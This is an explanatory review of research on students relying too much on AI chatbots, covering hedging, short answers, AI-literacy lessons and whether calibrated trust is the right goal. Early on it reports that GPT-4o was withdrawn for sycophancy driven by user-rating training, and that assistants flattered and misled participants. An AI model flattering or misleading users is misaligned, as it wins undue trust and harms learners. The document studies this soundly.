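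Developers have had trouble with this too. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it was too sycophantic. The company blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings will reward agreement if users, like the students in this experiment, can't tell when the model is misleading them.

The experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that conversation itself can also make people trust an assistant too much. In the last round of Experiment 3, where the assistant was always wrong, 42 percent of participants switched to its answer after a conversation, compared with 17 percent after a one-line message that gave the answer without any argument. Across the experiments, assistants that flattered participants in their first message were more likely to persuade them, although the researchers didn't assign flattery at random. GPT-5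 flattered people in 8 percent of comparable conversations and the older GPT-4.5 in 40 percent, so developers can evidently reduce flattery.

### Expressing doubt and saying less

In the 2026 study by Li and colleagues, a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty reduced the adoption of wrong answers, with mixed effects on learning. But constant hedging doesn't help learners identify which answers are wrong. If a chatbot gets 90 out of 100 answers right, and its hedging makes a learner 20 percentage points less likely to follow any answer, the learner will avoid two wrong answers but reject 18 more right ones. Li and colleagues conclude that learners need a more credible signal and need to stay engaged in learning even when they stop using the chatbot.

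Doubt would be more useful if it varied with the chance of error. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, people judged answers more accurately when the wording matched the model's confidence. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reviews earlier research in which hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced overreliance, though the size of the effect depended on the phrasing. It also describes a finding that sources helped people accept right suggestions and reject wrong ones, while explanations did not. A source lets a student check an answer against something the chatbot didn't write.

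Li and colleagues also tested a chatbot that gave shorter answers. Learners became better at detecting logical errors, probably because gaps in an argument are easier to see in a short answer, but they didn't consult other resources more often. Brevity is less likely to help with a plain false statement such as "divide by five", which is already short and contains no reasoning to check.

Simply telling people to be sceptical may do harm. The German research centre TRR 318 describes experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images with help from an AI whose advice gradually got worse. Urging them to distrust the AI didn't improve their performance and tended to make it worse. Scepticism may have made them reject good advice as well as bad.

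### Teaching students about AI

Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, argue that schools should make calibrated trust an explicit goal. They think people need a reasonably accurate picture of what a system can do and where it fails, so that they don't judge it by superficial cues. They propose a way of teaching machine learning but don't test whether it improves calibration.

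Two experiments with school students tested much shorter lessons. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned some high school seniors to read a text about how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it properly. All the students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong, and they adopted 52.1 percent of the wrong ones. According to a summary by the University of Warwick, the text didn't significantly reduce overreliance, and it made students reject correct advice more often.

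Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, had better results with a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. The workshop explained how language models work and fail, and also gave students practice in judging a chatbot's answers and improving their questions. Two days later, 116 students, of whom 76 had attended the workshop and 40 had not, used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot, and half of these questions left out important information.

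| Result | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the incomplete question | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up after accepting it | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score out of 20 | 11.38 | 10.29 |

Students who had attended the workshop also distinguished more clearly between the answers to complete and incomplete questions when judging whether the chatbot was correct. This is closer to calibration than general caution is, because it depends on the case. But timetables decided which classes attended, so the groups may have differed beforehand. The researchers also excluded 27 students who attended the workshop but missed the test.

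The workshop may have succeeded where the text did not because it gave students practice. But the studies also measured different things. Clerc and colleagues mostly tested whether students noticed badly posed questions, and a student who does that well can still accept a false answer to a well-posed question.

People who know more about AI aren't necessarily more cautious about it. In the study by Biswas and colleagues, participants who scored higher on AI literacy expected the AI to be more accurate before seeing any of its answers. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes research in which ChatGPT users overestimated their own performance, and those who knew more about AI did so by more. A course that mainly teaches students to get good results from chatbots could raise their confidence faster than their ability to catch errors.

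### When opinions and behaviour separate

A lesson may also change what students think of a chatbot without changing how they use it. *The Belief Update Gate* lists this as a possible failure of calibration but doesn't test for it. The best evidence comes from Experiment 2 by Jones and colleagues, in which nobody received feedback. Participants said the unhelpful assistant had made more incorrect statements than the helpful one (average ratings of 4.0 and 3.0 out of 7), but they adopted the two assistants' final answers almost equally often (89 and 90 percent of the time).

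Participants gave these ratings after the last conversation, so some may have formed their opinion too late to act on it. But the same gap appeared in Experiment 1, where feedback showed participants every error as it happened. They rated the unhelpful assistant's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, although 61 percent had just followed its advice. Feedback reduced their reliance, but by less than would be expected from their ratings.

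By contrast, Clerc and colleagues found that the workshop changed how students used the chatbot but hardly changed their answers to a questionnaire about AI, which included questions on trust. Those answers were also almost uncorrelated with students' scores on the science problems (0.01). The researchers warn that nobody had formally validated this version of the questionnaire for the age group. Still, a teacher who judged the workshop by asking students whether they trusted AI less would probably have concluded that it had failed.

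### Whether calibration is the right aim

Calibrated trust could be the wrong goal for education if correct help can prevent learning. If a chatbot never made a mistake in statistics, a student with perfectly calibrated trust would accept everything it wrote, and might finish the course unable to calculate a variance alone. Better calibration would not help, because the student would already be right about the chatbot. This objection becomes stronger as chatbots improve.

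Some evidence suggests that relying on AI can hurt students' learning even when its answers are good. In the high-school trial, GPT-4 improved practice results but lowered later exam scores. Mahmoud cites a review of 72 studies of programming education that found short-term gains in efficiency but weak transfer to independent skill. Mahmoud also cites a meta-analysis of science and technology education that found a positive average effect of AI on learning, but the effect disappeared after a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results. Results varied enormously between studies, so the corrected average doesn't mean that AI never helps students learn.

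One reply is that the student has calibrated their trust to the wrong contract, in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, by considering whether the chatbot gives correct answers rather than whether it teaches. Calibration would then still be a useful goal, but students would need a different kind of feedback. An answer key can show that the chatbot was right about variance, but students have to try another problem without the chatbot to find out whether it taught them anything.

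Mahmoud also replies that calibrated reliance is "a learning outcome in its own right". Software engineers have to decide when they can use AI-written code, so learning to make that decision is part of their education. The knowledge students need to catch an error is also often what the course is supposed to teach. A student who understands why the divisor is four has learned some statistics and can reject the chatbot's "yes" to five.

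But a student can judge a chatbot's reliability correctly without knowing the subject. A student could learn from a table of past results that a chatbot is 98 percent accurate on variance and still know nothing about variance. The objection is therefore a good reason not to make calibrated trust the only aim of a statistics course. Mahmoud would also have students explain, test and modify work they produced with AI. The student with the parcels, for example, could calculate the variance of a new sample a week later, without the chatbot, and explain the choice of divisor.
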